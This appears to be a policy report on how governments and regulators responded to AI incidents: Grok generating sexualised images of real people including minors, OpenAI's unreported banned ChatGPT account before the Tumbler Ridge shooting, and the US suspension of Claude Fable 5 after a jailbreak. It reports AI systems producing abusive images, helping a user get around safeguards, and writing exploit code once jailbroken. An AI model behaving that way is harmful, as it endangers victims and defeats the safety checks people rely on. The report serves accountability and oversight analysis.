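| Notification | July 2025, as soon as CAISI had a working attack | 3 August 2026 to OpenAI; by 4 August to Anthropic and GitHub |
| Notification to acknowledgement | Within one business day | At most 1 day (4 August) |
| Notification to containment | Within one business day | UK AISI stopped the agents 6 days before notification (28 July); material left online gone by 4 August |
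| Notification to remediation | Within one business day | At most 81 days for UK AISI's main security changes (23 October); unclear for the model's behaviour |
| Notification to closure | No formal closure | No formal closure |
| Notification to public disclosure | About six to ten weeks (12 September 2025) | 1 day (4 August) |

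## Grok's sexualised images and the regulators' deadlines in January 2026

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X used its chatbot, Grok, to undress real people, including children, in photographs. Grok is made by xAI, an AI company founded by X's owner, Elon Musk, and answers users' requests through its own X account. The pictures circulated in public, so finding the problem didn't require expert testers.

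xAI restricted Grok's image tools three days after Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, first contacted X. X announced a wider block within another week. Ofcom's investigation into whether X had broken the law was still open nine months later.

Grok reportedly made about 3 million sexualised images in less than two weeks, including thousands that appeared to show minors, according to the Resilient Media for Democracy Observatory (2026). Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more. The 3 million total works out to more than 200,000 images a day. At that pace, users would have made over 600,000 in the 72 hours India gave X to reply.

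### January day by day

| January 2026 | Governments | X and xAI |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | India tells X to remove obscene content and report back within 72 hours | |
| 3 | Malaysia sends its first notice | |
| 4 | | X says it will punish users who have Grok make illegal content |
| 5 | Ofcom contacts X and sets a deadline of 9 January | |
| 7 | India finds X's reply inadequate and asks for more | X replies to India and Malaysia |
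| 8 | Malaysia sends a second notice | xAI limits image generation and editing to paying subscribers |
| 9 | | X and xAI reply to Ofcom, and X replies to Malaysia again |
| 10 | Indonesia blocks Grok | |
| 11 | Malaysia blocks Grok | By now, X has blocked about 3,500 items and deleted over 600 accounts for India |
| 12 | Ofcom opens a formal investigation | |
| 15 | The Philippines announces a ban | By now, X has announced measures to stop the Grok account from making intimate images of people |
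| 21 | Malaysian officials meet X | |
| 23 | Malaysia lifts its block | |
| 26 | The European Commission opens a formal investigation | |
| 31 | Indonesia announces a conditional return | X has promised safeguards in writing |

### Deadlines for a reply

India's IT ministry wrote to X's chief compliance officer in the country on 2 January, according to News On AIR's *Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology issues notice to X* (2026). The ministry wanted X to remove unlawful content at once and to report by Monday 5 January on the technical and organisational measures it had taken or planned for Grok. According to a news report carried by LexisNexis, X asked for more time and the ministry gave it until 5 p.m. on 7 January.

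The letter came with the threat that X would lose "safe harbour", the rule that shields a platform from liability for what its users post. X sent a long reply describing its policies on taking content down. The reply did not include what X had removed or how it would prevent a repeat, government sources said in ThePrint's *Reply not adequate* (2026). A second notice followed. Officials still wanted to know what would stop Grok from creating such images in the first place, according to Outlook Business' *Grok Content Concerns*.

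Storyboard18's *After MeitY notice, X takes down obscene Grok content, deletes 600 accounts* (2026) attributes the figures for blocked content and deleted accounts to unnamed Indian officials, who also said that X had "accepted its mistake". Taking down a picture limits how far it spreads, but Grok can still make another one.

The Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission (MCMC) demanded technical safeguards in two notices, and X replied mainly by describing how users could report content. The commission said this ignored the risks in Grok's own design, according to Bernama's *Temporary Ban On Grok Effective Today* (2026). Malaysia's communications minister called the replies pro forma.

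These answers fit X's public position. On 4 January, X had said that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. Reporting tools and account bans are the obvious remedy if users are the problem, but India and Malaysia thought the problem was that Grok complied with users' requests.

Ofcom gave X until 9 January to explain what it had done to protect people in the UK, and Ofcom (2026) confirmed that X met the deadline. Ofcom refused a freedom of information request for X's reply because the law forbids its disclosure, so outsiders can't tell whether X gave Ofcom a better answer than it gave India and Malaysia.

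All three deadlines applied to an explanation. X could meet them, or nearly meet them, while Grok carried on as before.

### The paywall and the wider block

xAI announced the first product change on Thursday 8 January. It restricted image generation and editing to paying subscribers while it tried to fix lapses in its safeguards, according to a Reuters report republished in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Indonesia becomes first country to block xAI tool Grok*. When Reuters asked for comment on Indonesia's block two days later, xAI sent what looked like an automated reply: "Legacy Media Lies".

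Putting the tools behind a paywall probably cut the number of images, but it was partial containment at best because subscribers kept access. Daily Sabah's *UK's Ofcom probes X over Grok's sexualized AI images* described the change as an apparent attempt to deflect criticism. It also failed to satisfy Indonesian officials, who said their initial findings showed that Grok had no effective safeguards against pornographic images based on photos of real Indonesians, according to Michigan Public (2026).

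The second change targeted the images themselves. By 15 January, X had said it had taken measures to prevent the Grok account from creating intimate images of people. It also said it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity, as quoted in Briefly's *Ofcom continues X probe despite Grok 'nudify' fix*. Ofcom welcomed the measures but kept investigating X.

On 17 February, Ofcom announced a "behavioural audit" to check whether the wider block worked. Its researchers would use X and Grok through accounts and devices that Ofcom managed, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). The audit was to run in February and March. Ofcom's October update on the case doesn't include the results or how often Grok still complied with requests for sexualised images.

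The measures Ofcom welcomed also concerned the Grok account on X. People can use Grok outside X too, where Ofcom has much less power. The UK's Online Safety Act covers a chatbot only if its users can share content with each other, if it searches several websites or databases, or if it can generate pornography. Ofcom (2026) explained on 3 February that it therefore could not investigate the standalone Grok service for creating illegal images. It could only consider whether the service needed age checks for pornography.

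The UK's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, opened an investigation into X and xAI the same day. It is looking at whether they used personal data lawfully and whether Grok had appropriate safeguards. By April, the government had proposed a change to the Crime and Policing Bill that would let it close gaps in the law, according to Parallel Parliament's *Grok* (2026).

### How Malaysia and Indonesia ended their blocks

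Malaysia said its block would last until Grok had "effective safeguards", but did not define them. Officials met X on 21 January, X confirmed that the safeguards were in place, and Malaysia lifted the block two days later. According to Bernama's *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok* (2026), MCMC based the decision on X's explanations and "initial confirmation", and said it would keep monitoring.

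Indonesia waited longer, then agreed to restore access on the basis of X's promises. On 27 January, Grok was still blocked because the government wanted to be certain that it complied, according to Bernama's *Indonesia Maintains Block On AI Chatbot Grok Pending Compliance* (2026). Four days later, the ministry announced that Grok could return under certain conditions. X had promised in a letter to strengthen technical safeguards, restrict some features, tighten its policies and set up procedures for responding to incidents. Officials would check these measures afterwards and could block Grok again, according to ANTARA's *Indonesia allows Grok AI reopening under strict conditions*.

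X had announced its wider restrictions by 15 January, so at least eight of the 12 days of Malaysia's block and at least 16 of the 21 days of Indonesia's came after the announcement. X and each government therefore spent most of the block reaching agreement that X's changes were good enough. Italy's privacy regulator shortened that stage for ChatGPT by publishing its conditions. Malaysia and Indonesia might have saved some days in the same way. A precise condition, such as a maximum share of test prompts that produce sexualised images, would have given them something to check before restoring access.

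### What made X change Grok?

xAI introduced the paywall the day after India's extended deadline, the day before Ofcom's and on the same day as Malaysia's second notice. It may have wanted something to show the regulators. National blocks can't explain the paywall, because the first, Indonesia's, came two days later. But governments were also publicly condemning the images that week, and the timing alone can't separate the effect of that criticism from the effect of the deadlines.

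The wider block is even harder to attribute. In the week before it, two countries blocked Grok and Ofcom opened an investigation that could end in a fine of up to 10% of X's worldwide revenue. The European Commission's formal investigation cannot have been a direct cause, because it began 11 days after the block.

Grok's images drew publicity throughout this period. Deccan Herald's *MeitY flags misuse of X's AI tool Grok, seeks urgent compliance report* (2026) reports that an Indian member of parliament said she had raised the matter with the IT minister earlier on the day the ministry wrote to X. But the publicity also benefited X commercially. Storyboard18 reported that activity on the site surged after Grok went viral for putting people in bikinis. A company that gains users from a scandal has some reason to let it continue, so bad press would probably have worked more slowly without pressure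 from regulators.

The deletions in India are the clearest case of a demand producing a result, since the ministry had asked for action against content and accounts and X reported taking it. X's early replies to Malaysia suggest that the threat of fines and lost markets probably did more than any single deadline to bring about the changes to Grok itself. Malaysia asked for technical safeguards on 3 January, but X's replies described only a reporting button until after Malaysia had blocked Grok.

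### Ofcom's investigation after the fix

X's announcement did not settle Ofcom's investigation, because a company can deserve a penalty for releasing a faulty product even if it fixes it within a week. Ofcom was investigating whether X had assessed the risks before changing its service, taken appropriate steps to keep illegal images away from people in the UK, and removed those images quickly.

Ofcom's procedure is slow by design. It gathers evidence, sends the company a provisional decision if it thinks there was a breach, considers the company's response and then makes a final decision. Ofcom sent X the first legally binding requests for information in the week after it opened the case. In *Probe of X's Grok tests UK online safety enforcement pace*, Figueiredo and Hersey (2026) doubted from the start that the case would be quick, because of Ofcom's record and because the Act relies on risk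 assessments that the public can't see. Ofcom said in February that such cases typically take months.

By 14 October, Ofcom was still gathering evidence and had not issued a provisional decision, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026). It had narrowed the case to illegal content, partly to speed it up. During the investigation, Ofcom had also found that, in certain circumstances, accounts that had not proved their user's age could see pornography that X had placed behind an age gate. X made changes as soon as Ofcom raised this, which was one reason Ofcom could set aside the child-protection part of the case without ruling on it.

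That repair needed no fine, block or formal finding. Ofcom could point to a specific fault, and fixing it took nothing away from adult users who had verified their age. In January, by contrast, regulators were asking X to give up a popular feature, and for the first few days their requests were general.

Ofcom's chair, Sir Ian Cheshire, told MPs on 20 October that he had often heard the regulator described as slow or legalistic. He defended it partly by saying it had known little about Grok's image editing. "Until we got into the investigation, we did not know", he said, according to the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). This is a fair reason for a long investigation but a weaker defence of the law. X was supposed to assess the risks of a significant change before making it, yet the law did not ensure that Ofcom knew about the image editing before millions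 of images existed.

In May, X agreed to numerical targets for reviewing reports of illegal hate and terrorist content, and to send Ofcom performance data every quarter for a year (Ofcom, 2026). Similar figures for Grok, such as the share of requests to undress people that it refuses, would let Ofcom see whether the January fix lasted.

### The European Commission and India's new rules

The European Commission is examining whether X assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions to its platform, and whether it sent the Commission a risk report before adding them. The EU's Digital Services Act requires both. On the same day, the Commission extended an investigation into X's recommendation systems that it had started more than two years earlier, in December 2023, according to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services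 Act* (2026).

The Grok case had apparently not ended by 3 December 2026, when Vergnolle called it a "critical stress test" for the Act. An EU ban on AI tools that undress people took effect that week. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed another rule or should have enforced the ones it had. The ban should be quicker to enforce, because it should be easier to show that a tool undresses people than that a company's risk assessment was inadequate.

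India changed its rules within weeks. Amendments in force since 20 February give platforms two or three hours to take content down, instead of 24 to 36, according to LexisNexis' *What has government laid down on AI labelling?* (2026). The January letter had set no such fixed deadline for action on Grok itself. But the new deadline applies to each piece of content, so a platform could meet it every time without changing the model that makes the images.

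### Dated intervals

In this table, containment means the paywall of 8 January, except for Indonesia. For Indonesia, it means the country's own block of 10 January, because its first known message to X came two days after the paywall. Remediation means the wider block that X had announced by 15 January, assuming it worked.

| | UK (Ofcom) | India | Malaysia | Indonesia | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
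| Occurrence | Late 2025 | Late 2025 | Late 2025 | Late 2025 | Late 2025 |
| Discovery | By 5 January 2026 | By 2 January 2026 | By 3 January 2026 | By 10 January 2026 | By 26 January 2026 |
| Notification | 5 January | 2 January | 3 January | 10 January | Unclear; investigation opened 26 January |
| Notification to acknowledgement | At most 4 days (9 January) | At most 5 days (7 January) | At most 4 days (7 January) | At most 21 days (31 January) | Unclear |
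| Notification to containment | 3 days | 6 days | 5 days | Same day, by national block | Unclear; 18 days before the investigation opened |
| Notification to remediation | At most 10 days | At most 13 days | At most 12 days | At most 5 days | Unclear; at least 11 days before the investigation opened |
| Notification to closure | Still open after 282 days (14 October) | Unclear | 20 days (23 January), when the block ended; monitoring continued | 21 days (31 January), conditional | Apparently still open on 3 December, 311 days after the investigation opened |
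| Notification to public disclosure | Already public | Already public | Already public | Already public | Already public |

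## OpenAI and the Canadian government after the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, most of them at the local secondary school. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account more than seven months earlier over violent content but had not told the police. Two weeks after the shooting, Canadian ministers called the company to Ottawa to explain itself.

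Canada's privacy law didn't require OpenAI to report the account, and the ministers had no legal deadline to enforce. Their main leverage was the threat of a new law. OpenAI answered them within days, but none of its promises to the federal government had a deadline.

### What OpenAI knew in June 2025

OpenAI's software flagged the account in June 2025, and human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken the company's rules and whether to tell the police. They found no "credible and imminent planning", so OpenAI banned the account but did not refer it to the police. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice-president of global policy, described these events in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon.

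Reports differ on who decided not to contact the police. About a dozen employees debated whether to contact the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) and concluded that the posts didn't meet the standard, according to Tech Newsday's *Canada ‘disappointed’ as OpenAI fails to offer new safety protocols after B.C*. The Wall Street Journal reported that some employees had urged the company's leaders to notify the police, according to Engadget's *Canadian government demands safety changes from OpenAI*. British Columbia alleges in court that the leaders rejected an internal recommendation to notify the police.

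If reviewers applied a rule that was too strict, loosening it could prevent a repeat. But if leaders overruled reviewers who already wanted to call the police, OpenAI also needed to change who makes the decision.

OpenAI contacted the RCMP only after the attacker's name became public, the day after the shooting. It then discovered that the attacker had used a second ChatGPT account, and told the police about that too. OpenAI's system for catching banned users who came back had missed this account. The ban, OpenAI's only known response in June 2025, had therefore failed to keep the attacker off ChatGPT.

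### From the summons to Altman's promises

Solomon and his staff contacted OpenAI over the weekend of 21 and 22 February, after news reports about the banned account. On Monday he announced that he had summoned the company's senior safety team to a meeting the next day, according to Taylor (2026), in *Minister to meet with OpenAI about Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*. The ministers of justice, public safety and culture joined him at the meeting on 24 February.

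The ministers wanted to know how OpenAI decides when to call the police, and what it would change. Solomon said afterwards that the company had presented "no substantial new safety measures", quoted in Bloomberg's *Canada Wants OpenAI to Give Safety Proposals After Mass Shooting* (2026). OpenAI said it would return shortly with proposals for Canada. Justice Minister Sean Fraser warned that the government would step in if changes did not come "very quickly", according to BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy puts balance between privacy and public*.

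Fraser's warning was vague, but it worked as a rough deadline for a reply. O'Leary sent her letter two days later, on 26 February, promising direct contacts for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, local helplines for people in distress and more work on the rules for police referrals. Solomon objected the next day that the letter had no detailed plan for carrying out these promises, according to Global News' *AI minister wants more clarity on OpenAI’s changes after Tumbler Ridge* (2026).

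On 4 March, Solomon held a video call with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and got more specific commitments. Altman agreed that OpenAI would recheck cases it had already flagged and report to the RCMP any that its newer rules would have caught. OpenAI would also write a full report on its new systems for identifying dangerous users and repeat offenders, according to Solomon's statement, which Ernst quotes in *OpenAI makes changes to safeguard Canadians, says Solomon*. Solomon said he would ask the Canadian AI Safety Institute, a government body, to examine OpenAI's model. He called these "immediate actions" in the statement but gave no dates.

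British Columbia's premier, David Eby, held separate talks with Altman. Altman agreed to apologise to the town, and OpenAI agreed to help the province recommend a national standard for when AI companies must report a user, according to Particle News.

### How OpenAI changed its threshold for calling the police

OpenAI's threshold in June 2025 was "credible and imminent planning". The newer one is an "imminent and credible risk" of harm to others. O'Leary said the newer criteria allow for users who never mention the target, means and timing of an attack, which suggests that reviewers previously looked for those details.

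Suppose a user spends weeks describing a school shooting they would like to carry out, but never names a school or a day. Under the old threshold, a reviewer would probably have only banned the user, but under the new one the reviewer could also refer them to the police.

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account if it discovered the account today. This is hard to check because OpenAI already knew about the shooting when it made that judgement. OpenAI also banned the account more than seven months before the attack, so a reviewer without hindsight might still have decided that the risk wasn't imminent.

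OpenAI had loosened the threshold "several months" before the letter of 26 February, and therefore before the attack. It did not answer when Global News asked for the exact date. If OpenAI had rechecked its recent bans then, it should by its own account have referred the attacker to the police before the shooting. It is unknown whether the police could then have prevented it. Altman confirmed such a recheck only in March, after Solomon asked for one.

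OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published on 28 April, describes the process in more detail. Software flags a conversation, and trained staff read it in context. They pass on a small number of serious cases for deeper investigation, which assesses the risk using "structured criteria" that the post doesn't list. Two days later, Solomon was still complaining that the government didn't understand the "black box" of OpenAI's threshold, according to Narcity's *Ottawa to wait for OpenAI info on Tumbler Ridge*.

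### The privacy objection

A lower threshold for reporting sends more private conversations to the police, and most people who write about violence never commit any. They may be writing fiction, discussing the news or describing frightening thoughts they want help with. Some might stop looking for help if they thought the police could read what they wrote.

The rarity of attacks makes this problem worse. Suppose OpenAI's software flags one million users in a year, and ten of them are planning an attack. If reviewers refer nine of those ten to the police, along with 1% of the others, the police receive nine useful reports and about 10,000 mistaken ones. A stricter threshold might reduce the mistaken reports to 100 but catch only five of the ten attackers. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI hasn't published the real ones.

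A mistaken report can put someone in jail. OpenAI has cited a case in Brazil as evidence that referrals help. According to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026), the company told the FBI about a farmer who had allegedly discussed killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers, and the FBI passed this to Brazil's justice ministry. The farmer spent 54 days in custody before his release with an electronic bracelet. He denies guilt, and his lawyer says OpenAI handed over only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. The referral may have saved a child's life, but a court will find it harder to judge the farmer's intentions if it sees only his messages.

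Privacy is a weaker argument for not reporting the Tumbler Ridge account to police, because OpenAI's staff had already read the conversations and thought them serious enough for a ban. The newer threshold doesn't seem to have overwhelmed police with reports. OpenAI made just over 200 referrals worldwide between July and September 2026, or about two a day, although it gave no earlier figure for comparison.

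Eby complained that OpenAI set the threshold itself and faced no consequences for missing it. A legal threshold would not solve the privacy problem, but Parliament would debate the threshold in public and courts could review it. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), an assessment of the government's online safety bill, lists protection against unreasonable search and seizure among the rights the bill may affect.

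### Which promises had OpenAI kept by late 2026?

The table covers the promises to Solomon and Eby.

| Promise | Due date | Known progress |
|---|---|---|
| Set up a direct contact for Canadian police | None | OpenAI said it had done so |
| Keep improving the referral criteria with the Canadian government and experts | None | Unclear |
| Get better at catching banned users who return | None | Unclear |
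| Direct users in distress to local help | None | OpenAI said in April that ChatGPT offered local crisis resources |
| Recheck flagged cases under the newer criteria | None | Under way in March; results unknown |
| Write a report on new systems for identifying dangerous users | None | Apparently unpublished |
| Consider how to include Canadian experts in reviews | None | Unclear |
| Apologise to Tumbler Ridge | None known | Done by 28 April |
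| Help British Columbia recommend a national reporting standard | None known | Unclear |

The apology is the easiest to confirm because Altman made it in a public letter, which *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported on 28 April. The evidence for the police contact is OpenAI's own statement, as reported by DW. The recheck may be the most valuable promise because it could uncover other dangerous users whom OpenAI banned but never reported. Solomon said in March that Altman had told him it was already under way, according to The Logic. The 200 referrals might include cases found by the recheck, but OpenAI didn't break them down by country or say what prompted them.

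British Columbia alleges in its lawsuit that OpenAI never delivered the safety reforms it had promised, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). No court has tested this claim, and OpenAI seems to have delivered at least one of the reforms, the police contact. Without due dates, it is hard to show that OpenAI is late. Italy's privacy regulator could fault OpenAI's information campaign in 2023 because the regulator had set a deadline and described what it wanted.

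The Canadian government also struggled to get information. Solomon said on 10 April that the Canadian AI Safety Institute had access to all of OpenAI's protocols and was working on a report, according to Narcity's *AI safety institute looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026). On 30 April he said the institute was still working out exactly what it would receive. The institute doesn't appear to have published a report since.

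In September, the magazine Mother Jones published details of the attacker's alleged conversations with ChatGPT, which had reportedly described how effective a shotgun would be in a classroom. Solomon's office said he hadn't known about the specific conversations, according to *AI minister not aware of specifics of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT interactions* (Karadeglija, 2026). The magazine's reporter also found that ChatGPT had taught the attacker how to get around its safeguards, according to *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026).

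If the details are right, OpenAI also had to fix how ChatGPT responded. The promises of February and March mostly concerned what happens after OpenAI flags a user. Seven months after the Ottawa meeting, the minister had learned more about ChatGPT's answers from a journalist than from the talks.

On 30 October, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would give all users less detail about past mass attacks and teenagers less practical information about weapons. ChatGPT would also be able to end chats with users who seemed fixated on violence, and OpenAI might pause their accounts after several such chats, according to Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026). The announcement came 248 days after the Ottawa meeting but only five weeks after the Mother Jones story, so publicity may have mattered more than the talks.

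This time OpenAI gave rough dates. It said the safeguards would start to appear within weeks, and that it would publish a safety report in early 2027 and every six months after that. OpenAI will choose which figures the reports include.

### A bill and a lawsuit

In April, Solomon argued against legislating before the government had seen OpenAI's information, saying that "hard cases make bad laws". The government had not yet decided whether its planned online harms law would cover chatbots. Six weeks later, on 10 June, it introduced Bill C-34, which covers chatbots and would create a new regulator (Karadeglija, 2026, *Ottawa moves to bar kids under 16 from social media, regulate chatbots*).

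The federal AI bill would require chatbot companies to act "responsibly", reduce the risk of harmful content and have crisis protocols for self-harm, suicide or violence. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, who runs the advocacy group Artificial Intelligence Governance and Safety Canada, called it an important first step whose effect depends on the details, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’ but safety advocates say more work* (2026). British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, welcomed the bill but said it fell short of what the province wanted.

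Bill C-34 was still before Parliament on 19 October, when the government tabled its assessment of how the bill affects constitutional rights. More than eight months after the shooting, Canada had no new law in force setting out when OpenAI must report a dangerous user or how quickly it must fix its safeguards. The US talks over Claude Fable 5 that summer also had no published timeline, but the US government had suspended the model before they began.

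British Columbia and the local school board sued OpenAI and Altman in a California federal court on 21 September. Their first claim is that OpenAI negligently failed to warn the police. It draws on *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, a 1976 case that made psychotherapists responsible for protecting people whom their patients seriously threaten. *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma, 2026) reports that no court has applied that duty to an AI company. OpenAI hasn't yet answered the substance of the claims and says they should be argued in British Columbia.

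The plaintiffs want money for costs such as policing, health care and a replacement school. A win could give AI companies a strong financial reason to report threats sooner, but it would come years after the shooting and might not establish how many hours or days companies have to report a threat.

### Dated intervals

The table has separate measurements for the two notifications in this case. OpenAI told the police about the attacker's account, and ministers later told OpenAI they wanted changes to its safeguards and referral rules.

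| | The attacker's account | OpenAI's safeguards and referral rules |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | By June 2025 | By June 2025 |
| Discovery | June 2025, by OpenAI | Unclear; OpenAI changed its criteria several months before 26 February 2026 |
| Notification | 11 February 2026 at the earliest, to the RCMP; at least 226 days after discovery | 21 or 22 February 2026, to OpenAI |
| Notification to acknowledgement | Unclear | At most 3 days (24 February) |
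| Notification to containment | OpenAI banned the account at least 226 days before notification, but the attacker used a second one | No temporary step known |
| Notification to remediation | Too late to prevent the attack of 10 February | New criteria already in place, according to OpenAI; police contact apparently within about two months; the rest unclear |
| Notification to closure | Unclear | No formal closure |
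| Notification to public disclosure | At most 11 days (by 22 February) | Already public |

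## The US suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two AI models that Anthropic had released three days earlier, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for everyone that evening. The department lifted its order on 30 June, after Anthropic built a new safeguard and made several promises. Fable 5 was available again the next day.

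Anthropic's best models were already offline when its talks with the US government began, so it had a strong reason to settle quickly, whereas Canada's ministers could only threaten OpenAI with a future law. But the US government never published a deadline for the fix or a test that the fix had to pass.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, which Anthropic says finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations in Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws before attackers can use them. Fable 5 was for the general public, and its classifiers blocked requests that looked like hacking. Anyone who got past those classifiers might gain abilities that Anthropic had meant only for its Glasswing partners.

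### From launch to return

| Date in 2026 (Eastern time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| 11 June | Amazon tells the government about a jailbreak of Fable 5 |
| 12 June, 1 p.m. | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | The Commerce Department's directive arrives |
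| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Users lose access |
| 14 June | Security researchers publish an open letter against the directive |
| 15 June | Talks at the Commerce Department end without a result |
| 23 June | An Anthropic customer sues the government |
| 26 June | The department lets listed US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The department lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 worldwide |

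### How the government heard about the jailbreak

Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found the jailbreak while testing Fable 5 in its first days. The jailbreak got the model to point out software flaws, which its safeguards should have prevented. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Amazon promptly told Anthropic, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026).

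The government learned of the jailbreak on 11 June, when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, described it to White House officials and then to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Sources familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that Jassy happened to bring it up on a call about something else. If so, the government learned of the problem by luck. But a source quoted in *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours*, a Politico report by Cai and Haslett (2026), said Amazon was answering a government request for feedback.

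At least five other companies called officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The White House asked the National Security Agency (NSA) to help review the problem. The NSA replied that users could remove Fable 5's guardrails, according to WIRED's *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House Over Claude* (2026).

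Before the launch, testers including the US government and UK AISI had spent thousands of hours attacking those guardrails, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None found a "universal" jailbreak, meaning one that opens up a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic had warned at launch that narrower jailbreaks were still possible, and it says the government approved the release. It therefore saw Amazon's discovery as the sort of flaw everyone had expected, but officials considered it a reason to suspend access.

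### Did Anthropic refuse to fix it?

David Sacks, a White House adviser and former "AI czar", gave the administration's account on X the day after the directive. He said officials had asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). Officials told Cai and Haslett that they had spent a frantic 24 hours trying to get Anthropic to pull Fable 5 voluntarily.

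People on Anthropic's side describe a much shorter warning. One told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on 12 June and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", without saying what the threat was. The Washington Post's *White House orders Anthropic to take down AI model Fable* (Duncan, De Vynck and colleagues) also reports the 90-minute deadline. Its two sources, who were familiar with the discussions, said officials had offered few details. A source in Daily Sabah's *Trump admin reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to pull AI models* said Anthropic had immediately asked what the threat was so that it could fix it.

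The two accounts of the timing may both be right. An official told Axios that the administration had already talked to Anthropic for hours early that Friday, so the 90-minute warning may have come at the end of a longer argument. The 90 minutes ran out at 2:30 p.m., and the directive arrived almost three hours later. But the accounts conflict on what Anthropic knew before the 1 p.m. call. Nolan's source says nobody had told the company about a national security threat.

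Whether Anthropic "refused" depends partly on what officials had asked for. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) cites a source familiar with the administration's thinking, who said Anthropic's initial position was that "this is not a real issue". A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company did not refuse to resolve it. Fable 5 was still online when the directive arrived, and Anthropic had been arguing that the jailbreak was minor. A company can offer to work on a fix and still decline to switch off its product, which would have looked like a refusal to an official who wanted the model offline that afternoon.

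Anthropic complained that it got no specifics, but it had a good idea which jailbreak officials meant. In its statement of 12 June, it said that the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that it had reviewed a report it believed to be the basis of the directive. It didn't know why officials thought the jailbreak so dangerous, or what fix would satisfy them.

The NSA seems to have considered whether users could get past the safeguards, whereas Anthropic considered what an attacker would gain by doing so and concluded that it was very little. In Anthropic's tests, less capable models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same software flaws, and every model tested could reproduce the code that exploited one of them. Sacks, by contrast, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" (quoted in Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier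 AI*). Neither Amazon's report nor the NSA's review appears to be public, so it is hard for outsiders to judge which side is right.

### What the directive said

In a letter to Anthropic, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company not to give foreign nationals access to either model without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The requirement applied "until further notice", according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The letter explained how to apply for a licence but not how Anthropic could get the requirement lifted.

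Lutnick's letter said that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter did not say which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. According to Anthropic, the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and the company had to infer that the problem was the jailbreak.

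The department used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on a single company immediately and without public rule-making. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that such a letter doesn't need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments. This helps explain how the government could act a day after Amazon's warning. Kessler also said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, according to S&P Global (2026).

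Lawyers disagreed about whether the directive was legal. Fable 5 is a hosted model, so its users never receive a copy, and Harvard Law Review questions whether using it counts as an export. Rozenshtein, a law professor, considered the legal basis plausible but the facts unclear. Anthropic complied and negotiated. A company that loses its main product overnight can rarely wait for a court, even if it expects to win. One of Anthropic's customers, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June, according to War on the Rocks, and the department lifted the controls a week later.

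### Why everyone lost access

US export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. The directive therefore applied to a French student in Ohio as well as a user in Paris. Anthropic had no reliable way to tell the student from an American classmate. The R Street Institute notes that people can sign up for an online AI service with little more than an email address and can disguise their location with a virtual private network.

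The directive took effect immediately, so Anthropic had no time to build a nationality check. With a few weeks' notice, it might have kept the models running for customers whose staff's nationality it could verify. Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout.

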